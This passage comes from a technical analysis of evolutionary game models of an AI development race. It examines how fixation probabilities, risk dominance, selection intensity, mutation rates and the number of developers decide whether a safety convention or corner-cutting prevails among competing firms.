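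*Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) calls a strategy that gains in this way spiteful and shows that spite is most advantageous in the smallest populations. With only two developers, the outcome depends solely on which strategy earns more when the two meet, so UNSAFE is ahead at any setback probability below 1. The paper credits Schaffer (1988) with the point that, in a finite population, the strategy with the highest absolute payoff need not have the highest payoff relative to others. Copying depends on relative payoffs. A developer that compared its earnings with its own past earnings instead of a rival's would notice the fall from 1 to 0.90 and go back to SAFE. The small-population result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that developers compare their earnings only with one another's.

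The same effect makes cooperation hard to start in small groups. Nowak and colleagues studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a single player using tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, enters a population that always defects. With standard payoffs and weak selection, tit-for-tat is more likely to take over a large population than a neutral strategy would be if the game lasts more than three rounds on average. The game must average more than 6.75 rounds in a population of four and more than 10.5 in a population of three, because helping a competitor puts a player at a greater relative disadvantage when the population is very small.

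The direction of selection can change more than once as a population grows. In one game analysed by Taylor and colleagues, both strategies are stable in an infinite population. With up to three players, selection favours the second strategy. From four to nine, it opposes either strategy replacing the other. From ten to 76, it favours the first strategy taking over, although a single player using that strategy is at a disadvantage. From 77 on, it again opposes either replacement.

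The race game has a simpler pattern. At a setback probability of 0.70 and β = 0.1, a lone corner-cutter earns more than its rivals in a population of up to ten. From 11 to about 44, it earns less than they do but is still more likely than a neutral mutant to take over. Above that, selection opposes both its invasion and its takeover. Most of the race papers use a population of Z = 100, which puts the convention in the range where it is safest from a single defector.

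### Does the problem disappear in large populations?

Nowak and colleagues show that if residents do strictly better against each other than a mutant does against them, the mutant's fixation probability falls to zero as the population grows, provided the payoffs and the intensity of selection stay fixed. *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* shows that when both conventions are stable, the chance of replacing either one becomes exponentially small in large populations. That result is for the Moran process, but the copying rule in the race papers behaves similarly. At a setback probability of 0.70 and β = 0.1, doubling the population from 100 to 200 cuts a lone corner-cutter's chance of taking over from about one in 1,100 to one in 230,000.

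At this setback probability, the race is a stag hunt in which mutual safety is the best outcome. *More can be better* (Pires and Broom, 2022) proves that in such a game, under the Moran process, a single defector's chance of overturning a cooperative convention always falls as the population grows. A single cooperator's chance of overturning a convention of defection can rise with population size over some range before it falls. A larger population therefore better protects a safety convention from a single unsafe developer, but it does not always make an unsafe convention harder to overturn.

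Molina and Earn (2021), however, prove in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* that for any finite population, however large, there are games in which selection opposes a mutant's invasion but favours its fixation. In their example, 200 individuals play a snowdrift game in groups of five, each deciding how much to contribute to a shared good. Mutants that contribute slightly more or less than the residents earn less while they are rare. Yet in ten million simulations for each mutant strategy, these mutants took over more often than the neutral rate of one in 200.

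This is consistent with the result for large populations, because Molina and Earn choose the game after fixing the population size and use mutants that are almost identical to the residents. The payoff differences are tiny, so selection is weak whatever its nominal intensity. In the AI race, Always Safe and Always Unsafe are very different strategies, and even a small lead wins the whole prize, so their payoffs are rarely this close.

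They also find that in some snowdrift games, selection favours the mutant's fixation under one copying process and opposes it under another, even as the population grows. In other games, every process they consider gives the same answer once the population is large enough. Their proofs cover only mutants that differ slightly from residents, so the race game does not automatically belong to either class. Its fixation probabilities at ordinary values of β are therefore results for one particular copying rule, and the payoffs alone do not determine them.

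## Risk dominance and the long-run convention

At a setback probability of 0.70, a lone unsafe developer has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of overturning a safety convention among 100 developers. If developers keep experimenting, one eventually succeeds. How long the unsafe convention then lasts depends on how easily a lone safe developer can overturn it. Risk dominance is a criterion for comparing the two conventions to predict which takeover is more likely.

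### Betting on an unknown rival

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced risk dominance in 1988 for games with more than one equilibrium. Suppose a developer has no idea what its rival will do and gives SAFE and UNSAFE equal odds. The risk-dominant strategy is the one with the higher expected payoff, so SAFE is risk-dominant if

E(SAFE, SAFE) + E(SAFE, UNSAFE) > E(UNSAFE, SAFE) + E(UNSAFE, UNSAFE).

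The "risk" in the name is uncertainty about the rival's choice. The risk of a setback matters only through the payoffs. In the simplified short race, the condition becomes 1 + 0 > 2q + q, so q must be below one third, which is the same as

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

At s = 1.5 the threshold is 0.778.

A convention can be better for everyone without being risk-dominant. At a setback probability of 0.70, developers earn 1 each if all are safe and 0.45 each if all are unsafe. But against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe, SAFE earns 0.5 on average and UNSAFE earns 0.675, so UNSAFE is risk-dominant. Harsanyi and Selten originally held that rational players would settle on the equilibrium with the higher payoff for everyone, but Harsanyi abandoned that view in 1995. Developers in the race model copy one another instead of reasoning about equilibria, so the copying process determines which convention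 prevails.

Risk dominance also differs from stability. At 0.70, both conventions are evolutionarily stable, but a developer that abandons the safety convention alone loses only 0.10, while one that abandons the unsafe convention alone loses 0.45. In a two-player game like this one, the risk-dominant convention is the one with the larger loss from leaving, so the unsafe convention is risk-dominant here. It also has the larger basin of attraction, meaning the range of starting mixtures that lead to it. *Fixation in large populations* (2014) calls a strategy risk-dominant if it needs less than half the population to start spreading. SAFE needs 82 per cent at 0.70.

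### The ratio of the two takeovers

The link between risk dominance and fixation follows from the earlier derivation. There, φ(i) was the chance that everyone ends up unsafe when i developers are unsafe now, and going from i to i + 1 unsafe developers added γ(i) times as much to φ as the step before. The last step, from Z − 1 to Z, therefore adds γ(1)γ(2)…γ(Z − 1)φ(1). Since φ(Z) = 1, this last increment is also 1 − φ(Z − 1), the chance that one remaining safe developer converts everyone else. That is ρ_SAFE, and φ(1) is ρ_UNSAFE, so

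ρ_SAFE/ρ_UNSAFE = γ(1)γ(2)…γ(Z − 1).

Under the copying rule of the race papers, each γ(i) equals e^(β[f_S(i) − f_U(i)]). Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the ratio depends only on the sum of the payoff differences over all mixed populations. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2×2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, work out this sum for any game with two strategies. With the simplified short-race payoffs, their formula gives

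ρ_SAFE/ρ_UNSAFE = exp{βu[(1 − 3q)Z/2 − 1 + q]},

where u = B/(2W), or 50 in the standard example. In a large population the term with Z dominates, and SAFE is more likely to replace UNSAFE than the reverse if q is below one third. Harsanyi and Selten's equal odds reappear because the sum counts every mixture once, from one unsafe developer to one safe developer, and the average mixture is half and half. The selection intensity β multiplies the whole exponent, so it changes the size of the ratio but not which side of 1 it falls on.

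If new strategies are rare, the population is uniform nearly all the time and occasionally flips from one convention to the other. Han and colleagues calculate the stationary distribution, which is the share of time the population spends in each state. If there are only two strategies and developers try them equally often, the safety convention's share is ρ_SAFE/(ρ_SAFE + ρ_UNSAFE).

For a population of any size, the exponent is positive when

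q < (Z − 2)/(3Z − 2).

At s = 1.5, this requires a setback probability above 0.905 for three developers, 0.846 for five and 0.781 for 100. At a setback probability of 0.80, the simplified game favours SAFE in the long run only if there are more than 14 developers. Antal and colleagues trace the correction to the modelling convention that no player plays against itself. If self-interaction counted, the large-population condition would apply at every population size.

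### How long is the long run?

At a setback probability of 0.70, SAFE is an ESS, and among 100 developers at β = 0.1, selection opposes takeover by a lone corner-cutter. The unsafe convention still prevails in the long run, because a lone safe developer is far less likely to take over an unsafe population than a lone corner-cutter is to take over a safe one. The full payoffs give the following takeover probabilities on either side of the threshold, again for 100 developers and β = 0.1.

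| Setback probability | One unsafe developer overturns the safety convention | One safe developer overturns the unsafe convention | Long-run convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 4 × 10⁴¹ | UNSAFE |
| 0.75 | 1 in 8 × 10¹¹ | 1 in 6 × 10²⁵ | UNSAFE |
| 0.80 | 1 in 9 × 10²⁵ | 1 in 10¹⁵ | SAFE |

In the first row, the safety convention survives about 1,100 experiments with corner-cutting on average. After it falls, it effectively never returns.

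The second row has the same long-run outcome as the first, but if one developer a day tried cutting corners, the safety convention would last about two billion years. In the third row the long-run outcome favours SAFE, but a lone safe developer would take even longer to convert an industry that started out unsafe. Antal and colleagues note that strong selection makes both takeovers very unlikely in such games, so the population can take a very long time to approach its long-run average. At 0.75 and 0.80, then, the starting convention predicts what anyone would observe much better than risk dominance does.

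### Compliance, dilemma and innovation

Han and colleagues combine the risk-dominance threshold with the one for collective preference, which divides the short race into three zones. At s = 1.5 they are:

- the compliance zone, with p_r above 0.778, where developers are better off if all are safe and copying favours SAFE;
- the dilemma zone, from 0.333 to 0.778, where they are better off if all are safe but copying favours UNSAFE;
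- the innovation zone, below 0.333, where they are better off if all are unsafe and copying favours UNSAFE.

A higher speed advantage raises both boundaries. At s = 3 the dilemma zone runs from 0.667 to 0.889, half as wide as at s = 1.5, but only because the innovation zone has expanded. The compliance zone has also halved.

Han and colleagues recommend regulating unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, where copying leads to an outcome that is worse for developers. But how long the regulation must last varies within the zone. Below 0.667, cutting corners has the higher payoff in any mixture of developers, so a penalty has to stay in place for as long as the race continues. Between 0.667 and 0.778, the safety convention can sustain itself once enough developers have joined it. At 0.75, for instance, a temporary programme could end once it had got more than 60 per cent of developers to play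 SAFE. The rest would then tend to switch because SAFE would have the higher payoff.

They also expect regulation to have no effect in the compliance zone, though they say encouragement could help where developers explore a lot and copy too little. The claim that regulation has no effect seems too strong for an industry that starts out unsafe. At 0.80, a lone safe developer has almost no chance of converting the others, but if somewhat more than 43 per cent of them switched together, the population would tip towards safety, so regulation that brought about such a switch could matter a great deal.

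So far, the zones have not predicted how people play. Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum setback risk at 0.6 for some pairs and 0.9 for others, with the risk-dominance threshold in between (about 0.66 with their way of totalling payoffs). They found no significant difference in unsafe play.

With more teams in each race, the compliance zone becomes very small. Han and colleagues extend risk dominance to N teams by adding up each strategy's payoffs over all possible group compositions. A safe team gets a share of the prize, B/(NW) per round, only in the one composition where everybody is safe. An unsafe team collects qB/W if it is the only unsafe one, half of that if there are two, a third if there are three, and so on. SAFE is therefore risk-dominant if 1/N is greater than q(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N). Writing H_N for the sum in brackets, the condition is

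p_r > 1 − 1/(N·H_N·s).

For two teams, H_N is 1.5 and the threshold is 0.778, as before. The threshold rises to 0.88 for three teams and 0.94 for five. The dilemma zone still starts at 0.333, so with five teams it covers about three fifths of possible setback probabilities.

With more than two teams, the strategy more likely to replace the other may not have the larger basin of attraction. At the five-team threshold, safety spreads only if more than about 70 per cent of developers are already safe, so the unsafe strategy has the larger basin. Yet in a large population, each strategy is about equally likely to replace the other, because the size of the payoff gaps matters as well as their direction. A safe team earns more than twice as much as an unsafe one when almost everyone is safe, but the gap is small when almost everyone is unsafe, because a safe team then earns nothing and its rivals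 earn very little.

### Five thresholds for one game

The table lists the five different thresholds found so far for the two-team short race, assuming large populations and s = 1.5. The one-third results hold only under weak selection.

| SAFE meets the condition if p_r is above | Condition on q | What the condition means | Unsafe share at which SAFE must earn more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333 | q < 1 | Developers earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe | None: compares two uniform populations |
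| 0.667 | q < 1/2 | A lone unsafe developer earns less than its safe rivals (ESS) | Close to zero |
| 0.733 | q < 2/5 | A lone unsafe developer is less likely to take over than a neutral mutant | One third |
| 0.778 | q < 1/3 | A safe takeover is more likely than an unsafe one (risk dominance) | One half |
| 0.833 | q < 1/4 | A lone safe developer is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant | Two thirds |

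The last four rows differ only in x, the share of developers who are unsafe when the payoffs are compared. The payoffs are again 1 − x for SAFE and q(2 − x) for UNSAFE. Setting x to zero, one third, one half and two thirds gives the four conditions in turn. SAFE does worse relative to UNSAFE as x rises, so each condition is harder to meet than the one before.

Risk dominance is a fairly indirect test of whether a few unsafe developers can overturn an existing safety convention, because half of the comparison concerns the return from an unsafe convention to a safe one. The invasion barrier and ρ_UNSAFE are more direct tests. Risk dominance is more useful to someone who does not know which convention an industry will start with, or who expects the convention to change several times.

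### Counting mistakes

Economists derived the same rule from a different model. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a population in which the more successful strategy always expands, so nobody copies a less successful one by accident. The only noise comes from mutations, which can be thought of as mistakes and can occur in every period. The population escapes a convention only if enough mistakes happen at once to cross the invasion barrier.

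In the standard race with 100 developers and a setback probability of 0.70, at least 19 developers must turn unsafe at once to overturn the safety convention, while at least 82 must turn safe at once to overturn the unsafe one. If each developer errs independently with a small probability ε, the chance of leaving the safety convention is of order ε¹⁹ and the chance of leaving the unsafe convention is of order ε⁸². As ε approaches zero, the second chance becomes negligible relative to the first, so the population spends nearly all its time in the unsafe convention. In general, the convention that takes more mistakes to escape prevails, and in a two-player game this is the risk-dominant one.

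Antal and colleagues show that this approach gives the same condition as the ratio of fixation probabilities, including the correction for small populations. In the race model, though, a single mutant can be enough to overturn a convention, because developers sometimes copy a strategy that earns less. When only simultaneous mistakes can overturn it, the expected wait grows exponentially with population size.

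Not all forms of imitation lead to the same result as these two processes. In Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo's model, players meet randomly chosen opponents and copy whichever strategy did better in those matches, rather than on average over all possible pairings. Suppose 100 developers are unsafe, the setback probability is 0.70, and two of them turn safe by mistake. If these two race each other, they earn 1 each while everyone else earns 0.45 on average, and the others copy them. Two mistakes and a lucky pairing are therefore enough to escape the unsafe convention, whereas escaping the safety convention takes ten mistakes, even if every defector races a safe rival. As a result, the safety convention prevails, which is better for everyone although it is not risk-dominant.

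That result depends on population size and on how rare mistakes are, so random matching doesn't guarantee that the better convention wins. *Equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching of players* proves that the risk-dominant strategy still prevails in small populations as mistakes become vanishingly rare. With the race payoffs at 0.70, "small" means fewer than 11 developers. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* reports that with a low but fixed mutation level and enough players, only a small fraction end up playing the strategy that is better for all.

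Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, raise a more basic objection, that if mutation stands for experimentation, people should experiment less when they are already doing well. Their example is a game in which everyone prefers the first of two conventions but the second is risk-dominant. Escaping the first takes mistakes by about 40 per cent of the population, and escaping the second takes about 60 per cent. With equal mistake rates, the second prevails. But if the mistake rate is ε near the second convention and ε^a near the first, the first prevails in a large population whenever a is above 1.5. To reverse the prediction in the limit, mistakes in the preferred convention have to become rare faster than mistakes in the other, so a constant ratio between the two rates is not enough. Bergin and Lipman prove more generally that a suitable choice of small mutation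 rates can support any long-run outcome that is possible without mutation.

The short race at a setback probability of 0.75 has almost the same barriers as their example. If unsafe developers make a mistake one time in 100, the prediction of a process that counts simultaneous mistakes would reverse once safe developers made mistakes less often than about one time in 1,000. That difference isn't far-fetched, since universal safety is the best outcome any developer can get at that risk. At a setback probability of 0.70, safe developers would have to make mistakes less often than about one time in 400 million.

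In the race model, a single mutant starts each takeover, so a difference in mutation rates multiplies the ratio of the two takeover rates instead of changing the exponent. At 0.70 and β = 0.1, safe developers would have to experiment less often than unsafe ones by a factor of more than 10³⁸ for the safety convention to prevail.

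## Selection intensity and mutation rates

At a setback probability of 0.75, risk dominance predicts that 100 developers will mostly be unsafe in the long run. That prediction assumed very rare mutations, but in the basic race it also holds when mutations are more frequent or selection is weaker. Antal and colleagues prove that, with two strategies, the same one is more common on average over the long run at every selection intensity β above zero and every mutation rate μ below 1. But β and μ affect how much more common it is and how long the population takes to approach that average, and both effects can be very large.

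### Why the more common strategy stays the same

The theorem applies if payoffs add up across opponents, copying depends only on the difference between two payoffs, and mutation is equally likely in both directions. Competition between AS and AU meets these conditions when each race has two developers.

Let D(j) be the average payoff of safe developers minus that of unsafe developers when j of the Z developers are safe.

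1. Each opponent adds a fixed amount to a developer's payoff, so D(j) is a straight line in j. The sum D(j) + D(Z − j) is therefore the same for every j. Call it λ.
2. Suppose that λ is zero. Then D(j) = −D(Z − j), which means that SAFE's lead with j safe developers equals UNSAFE's lead with j unsafe developers.
3. Copying depends only on this lead, and mutation treats the strategies alike. So the chance that SAFE gains a developer when j are safe equals the chance that UNSAFE gains one when j are unsafe.
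4. Swapping the names of the strategies would then change nothing. The population spends as much time with j safe developers as with j unsafe ones, and each strategy averages exactly one half.
5. Now raise one of SAFE's payoffs, so that λ becomes positive. In every mixed population, SAFE becomes more likely to gain a developer and less likely to lose one, so its average rises above one half. If λ is negative, the average falls below one half.

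Nothing in these steps depends on the size of β or μ. For the simplified short race,

λ = u[(Z − 2) − q(3Z − 2)]/(Z − 1),

where u is half the prize per round and q is the risk-adjusted speed. This is positive under the same condition on q that decides which convention is more likely to replace the other. With the full payoffs and 100 developers, SAFE is the more common strategy if the setback probability is above 0.778.

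### How much more common

If mutations are rare, the long-run share of SAFE follows from the ratio of the two takeover probabilities. The table gives it for 100 developers in the standard short race.

| Selection intensity (β) | p_r = 0.70 | p_r = 0.75 | p_r = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 29% | 42% | 56% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 4% | 92% |
| 0.1 | practically 0% | practically 0% | practically 100% |

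Each column stays on one side of 50 per cent, as the theorem requires. At β = 0.1, SAFE's share rises from 10 to 90 per cent as the setback probability increases from 0.776 to 0.780, so the change at the threshold is almost abrupt. The same rise in share spans setback probabilities from 0.759 to 0.797 at β = 0.01, and from about 0.59 to 0.97 at β = 0.001. With selection that weak, SAFE still passes one half at the threshold, but a policymaker would learn little from knowing which side of it an industry was on.

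Han and colleagues tested their short-race results at β = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, both with AS and AU alone and with the conditionally safe strategy added. They also ran the long race, and a range of race lengths, at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 1. They report that the patterns hold at every value tested. For AS and AU alone, the theorem guarantees that the 50 per cent line does not change with β, so this check could hardly have failed. All of these calculations assume that mutations are rare, and they say this assumption does not affect the analytical results. That is right for two strategies in two-team races, but with more strategies or more teams the mutation rate can matter, as shown below.

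### The same β in a long race

Selection intensity, β, affects copying only as a multiplier of the payoffs. In the short race with W = 100, the prize adds u = 50 per round, and two safe developers earn 51 each. If the race takes a million steps, the same prize adds only 0.005 per round, and two safe developers earn about 1 each. The usual β of 0.1 therefore produces much weaker selection in the longer race.

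Take 100 developers, one of them unsafe, at a setback probability of 0.80. In the short race, the unsafe developer earns 20 less per round than its rivals, and a safe developer that compares itself with it switches with probability 0.12. In the long race, it earns only 0.5 less, and the probability is 0.49. The unsafe developer earns roughly half as much as its rivals or a little more in both races, but in the long one the others hardly respond to the difference. (The small biases still add up over many steps in a population of 100, so selection isn't weak enough for the one-third law to hold exactly.)

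This complicates any comparison between race lengths at a fixed β. Han and colleagues plot the frequency of each strategy against the length of the race at β = 0.1. Lengthening the race changes the incentives, as intended, but also makes developers much less responsive to them. To keep responsiveness roughly constant, β would have to be about 50 times as high in the million-step race as in the short one. Whether that would be more realistic depends on whether companies react to absolute differences in earnings or to differences relative to what is normal in their industry, which can't be determined from the model.

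### How long a convention lasts

The lifetimes given earlier, such as two billion years for the safety convention at a setback probability of 0.75, assumed β = 0.1 and 100 developers. Counting the attempts needed to overturn a convention shows how its lifetime depends on both values. An attempt is one developer trying the other strategy while all the others follow the convention.

The earlier formula for the fixation probability has a sum of products in its denominator. When both conventions are stable, the largest of these products is the one that ends at the invasion barrier. Its logarithm is β times the total payoff disadvantage that the unsafe group has to overcome on the way there. In the simplified game this disadvantage starts at 1 − 2q and falls in a straight line to zero at the barrier, (1 − 2q)/(1 − q), so the total is the area of a triangle. The number of attempts needed to overturn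 the safety convention therefore grows roughly as

exp{βuZ(1 − 2q)²/[2(1 − q)]}.

The same reasoning from the other end gives, for the unsafe convention,

exp{βuZq²/[2(1 − q)]}.

In both cases, the exponent is the product of βuZ, half the first deviator's loss, and the share of developers who must switch before payoffs favour the deviators. At a setback probability of 0.75, a lone unsafe developer loses 0.25 and 40 per cent of developers must switch, so the exponent is 0.05βuZ. A lone safe developer in an unsafe industry loses 0.375 and 60 per cent must switch, so the exponent is 0.1125βuZ. Both conventions last exponentially longer as βuZ grows, but the duration of the unsafe one grows much faster.

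The exact sums, with the full payoffs and 100 developers, give the following lifetimes at 0.75. The times assume one attempt a day.

| β | βuZ | Attempts to overturn the safety convention | Time | Attempts to overturn the unsafe convention | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 520 | 17 months | 13,000 | 35 years |
| 0.02 | 100 | 4,400 | 12 years | 2.6 million | 7,100 years |
| 0.05 | 250 | 4.6 million | 13,000 years | 4 × 10¹³ | 10¹¹ years |
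| 0.1 | 500 | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2 billion years | 6 × 10²⁵ | 10²³ years |

UNSAFE makes up at least 96 per cent of the long-run average in every row. Yet a tenfold change in β, within the range that the race papers use, changes the expected life of a safety convention from less than two years to two billion years. Forecasting how long a real convention would last with this model would therefore require a good estimate of β, which is much harder to get than a rough estimate of the setback probability.

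A safety convention is also easier to overturn when there are fewer developers. With ten developers instead of 100 at β = 0.1, a convention at 0.75 falls after about 13 attempts on average. If the relevant population is a handful of leading companies, the long-run outcome could come quite soon.

Many arguments in biology rely on a population's stationary distribution. In *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics*, Black, Traulsen and Galla (2012) study how long a population takes to approach this distribution.

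A common shortcut for calculating these lifetimes treats the population as a continuous quantity with small random fluctuations. *Fixation in Evolutionary Games under Non-Vanishing Selection* (Mobilia and Assaf, 2009) compared it with exact calculations for games with two stable conventions under the Moran process. In a population of 100, the shortcut was off by about 7 per cent for small groups of mutants when payoffs had a weight of 0.1 in fitness, but its errors were exponentially large at a weight of 0.75. A takeover against strong selection requires a long run of unlikely steps, and an approximation built around typical fluctuations is inaccurate for the probability of such a run.

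### The small-mutation limit

If mutations are rare enough, one can ignore mixed populations and track only the moves between uniform ones. The rate of each move is the mutation rate times a fixation probability.

The small-mutation limit greatly reduces the computation required. A population of 100 developers has 5,151 possible compositions with three strategies and 176,851 with four, but in the limit only three or four states are needed. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (Veller and Hayward, 2015) gives an example with two populations of 20 and four strategies in each, where the full calculation would require solving about three million equations.

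By Veller and Hayward's rule of thumb, the rare-mutation approximation requires μ to be well below 1/Z², which is one in 10,000 for 100 developers. A mutant's fate typically takes up to about Z generations to settle, where a generation gives every individual one chance to change, and about μZ² further mutations occur in that time. Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, prove a looser requirement for games without stable coexistence. If the population is large relative to β times the payoffs, the approximate long-run distribution stays close to the true one when μ is small compared with 1/(Z ln Z), or about 0.002 for 100 developers.

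Their formulas also give the share of time a population is mixed, which the approximation leaves out. Without selection, if one update in 10,000 is a mutation to the other strategy, a population of 100 is mixed about 10 per cent of the time. In the short race, with a setback probability of 0.75, β = 0.1 and the same mutation rate, selection removes defectors faster, so a safe industry is mixed only about 1.5 per cent of the time.

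In games where each strategy does better when it is rare, a mutant neither dies out nor takes over. The population instead settles into a mixture and stays there for a time that grows exponentially with its size. Wu and colleagues show that the rare-mutation approximation then requires μ to be below the order of e^(−Z)/√Z, which for 100 developers is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, lower than the mutation rate of any real population. If selection is so weak that βZ is about 1, the requirement returns to the order of 1/(Z ln Z). AS and AU never coexist in this way with the standard parameters, but the problem can arise with conditional strategies in long races.

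It is hard to say whether AI developers meet even the looser requirement. Veller and Hayward point out that the mutation rate in learning models is per revision of strategy. If a company reconsiders its safety practices every week, a random experiment might be very rare per revision and still happen every few years. Antal and colleagues, however, expect people to try new strategies fairly often. The experiments with human players discussed later give some estimates, though not for companies.

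### When experimentation is frequent

The same mutation rate can be low for a small population and high for a large one. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2006), in *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations*, show that, without selection, a population of Z players with two strategies is mostly uniform if the mutation rate is below 1/(Z + 2) and mostly mixed if it is above. In their prisoner's dilemma example, a population of 50 spends most of its time near universal defection. With the same mutation rate but 10,000 players, the population stays near a mix with about 14 per cent cooperators, because new mutants keep arriving before selection removes the old ones.

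In the race, such a steady supply of new defectors can overturn a safety convention by itself. Let x be the unsafe share in a large population and Δ the payoff of unsafe developers minus that of safe ones. On average, x moves in proportion to

(1 − μ)x(1 − x)tanh(βΔ/2) + μ(1/2 − x).

The first term represents copying. Its hyperbolic tangent, tanh, comes from taking the chance that a safe developer copies an unsafe one and subtracting the chance that an unsafe developer copies a safe one. The second term represents experimentation, which always pulls the population towards an even split between safe and unsafe developers.

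At a setback probability of 0.70 and a selection intensity of β = 0.1, a mutation rate of 1 per cent keeps about 2 per cent of developers unsafe. The convention holds because copying removes unsafe developers as fast as mutation adds them. As the mutation rate rises, the unsafe share grows and unsafe developers earn relatively more, so copying favours SAFE less strongly. At a mutation rate of about 2.7 per cent, with a tenth of developers unsafe, copying can no longer offset mutation. The unsafe share then rises to about 98 per cent, without any unlucky run of copying errors. At a setback probability of 0.75, the convention withstands mutation rates of up to about 16 per cent.

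Frequent experimentation can also overturn an unsafe convention. At a setback probability of 0.80, SAFE is risk-dominant, but a lone safe developer has almost no chance of converting an unsafe industry. Once about 18 per cent of updates are random, the industry shifts towards safety, and about 86 per cent of developers end up safe.

Risk dominance therefore predicts the outcome better when developers experiment a lot than when they hardly experiment. With enough random trials, only the risk-dominant convention survives. But more experimentation makes the outcome less one-sided. At 0.80 and β = 0.1, SAFE averages only about 56 per cent in a large population if half of all updates are random.

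### More than two strategies

With three or more strategies, the mutation rate can change the ranking. Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008), in *Mutation—selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, work out the conditions for large populations under weak selection. Let a_ki be the payoff of strategy k against strategy i, and let n be the number of strategies. Without selection, each strategy has an average share of 1/n. Strategy k exceeds that share if

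L_k + ZμH_k > 0,

where

L_k = (1/n) Σ_i (a_kk + a_ki − a_ik − a_ii)

and

H_k = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j (a_kj − a_ij).

When mutations are rare, L_k determines whether selection favors strategy k. It averages the risk-dominance comparisons between k and each other strategy, because a rare mutant meets only one resident strategy at a time. Frequent mutations keep all strategies at roughly equal numbers, so the relevant quantity is H_k, which compares k's payoff against an equal mixture of strategies with the average payoff in that mixture.

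One of their examples adds loners, who stay out of the game and earn nothing, to a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 10 each, and two defectors earn 2 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 11 and the cooperator earns 1. Defectors therefore earn 1 more than cooperators against either opponent. But cooperators are much better than defectors at displacing loners, and when mutations are rare, this makes cooperation the most common strategy. Once Zμ exceeds 2, defection is the most common. In another three-strategy game, changing only the mutation rate produces six different orderings of the strategies relative to the average share of one third, and simulations with 30 players matched the predicted frequencies.

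These conditions also apply to the short race with AS, AU and the conditionally safe strategy CS, which starts SAFE and then copies its rival. In a short race, CS does practically as well as AS against every rival, because one safe round is enough to lose the prize to AU. Putting the simplified payoffs into the formula, AU has more than a third of the population on average if

q > (3 + 2Zμ)/(9 + 5Zμ).

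AU exceeds its neutral share when q > 1/3 if mutations are very rare, and this threshold approaches 2/5 as mutations become frequent. At s = 1.5, the setback probability above which AU falls short of its neutral share falls from 0.778 with very rare mutations to 0.762 at Zμ = 1 and towards 0.733 with frequent mutations. More frequent mutation therefore slightly favours safety here.

The reason is mainly that AS and CS are nearly interchangeable in the short race, so a developer that picks one of the three strategies at random starts safe two times out of three. The merits of conditional safety have little to do with it. Antal and colleagues use the same equivalence in reverse when they list a strategy several times to represent mutants choosing it more often. Splitting SAFE into two near-identical strategies therefore makes mutation favour SAFE, perhaps unintentionally. A modeller who instead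 added several varieties of corner-cutting would tilt the result towards UNSAFE.

### More than two teams in a race

The theorem also fails when three or more teams compete in one race. A safe team gets part of the prize only if all its rivals are safe, so its payoff is no longer a sum of separate contributions from each opponent, and D(j) is no longer linear. The ranking depends on the sum of the payoff differences over all mixed populations when mutations are rare, but on the difference when the population is evenly split if mutations are very frequent.

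With two teams, the setback probability above which SAFE is the more common strategy is the same whether mutations are rare or almost every update is random. With three teams at s = 1.5, it rises from 0.879 with rare mutations to 0.905 when almost every update is random. With five teams, it rises from 0.942 to 0.978, and the already small compliance zone loses more than half its width. The threshold rises because SAFE's advantage in large groups comes mostly when nearly the whole population is safe, and frequent mutation keeps the population out of that state.

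### Copying that depends on ratios

The copying rule in the race papers depends on the difference between two payoffs, while reproduction in the standard Moran process depends on their ratio. Both lead to the same condition under weak selection, but Antal and colleagues show that the theorem does not hold for the standard Moran process under strong selection.

In the short race with a setback probability of 0.80, for example, a lone unsafe developer among 100 earns 30.5 while its rivals average 50.5, and a lone safe developer earns 0.6 while its rivals average 15.6. Leaving the safety convention therefore puts a developer further behind its rivals in absolute terms, by 20 rather than 15, but leaving the unsafe convention puts it much further behind in relative terms, with only 4 per cent of its rivals' average payoff rather than 60 per cent.

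If fitness in the Moran process equals the payoff, with no baseline added, the long-run threshold with rare mutations rises from 0.778 to about 0.829, so at 0.80 the long-run convention is UNSAFE instead of SAFE. Antal and colleagues note that the theorem holds again if fitness grows exponentially with payoff, because the process then depends on payoff differences. So the result does not require the copying formula in the race papers, but it does require that adding the same amount to everyone's earnings leaves behaviour unchanged. That is a strong assumption for companies, since a gap of 15 probably matters more to a firm earning 0.6 than to one earning 50.

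### Mutation rates that differ

The theorem assumes that a safe developer is as likely to try UNSAFE as an unsafe one is to try SAFE. When both rates are small, a difference between them multiplies the ratio of the two takeover rates. How much this matters depends on βuZ. At a setback probability of 0.75, with 100 developers and β = 0.01, the two conventions would be equally common if unsafe developers tried SAFE about 24 times as often as safe developers tried UNSAFE. At β = 0.1, they would have to do so about 7 × 10¹³ times as often. Under strong selection, no plausible constant difference in rates would reverse the ranking.

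Mutation rates may also depend on the state of the industry. Besides satisfaction with high payoffs, Bergin and Lipman mention long experience of a situation, which should make experiments rarer, and complexity, which should make miscalculations more common. They also cite work by Lawrence Blume in which the mutation rate in a state falls quickly with the number of times the population has been in that state. A convention then becomes harder to dislodge the longer it lasts, and early history can decide the long-run outcome.

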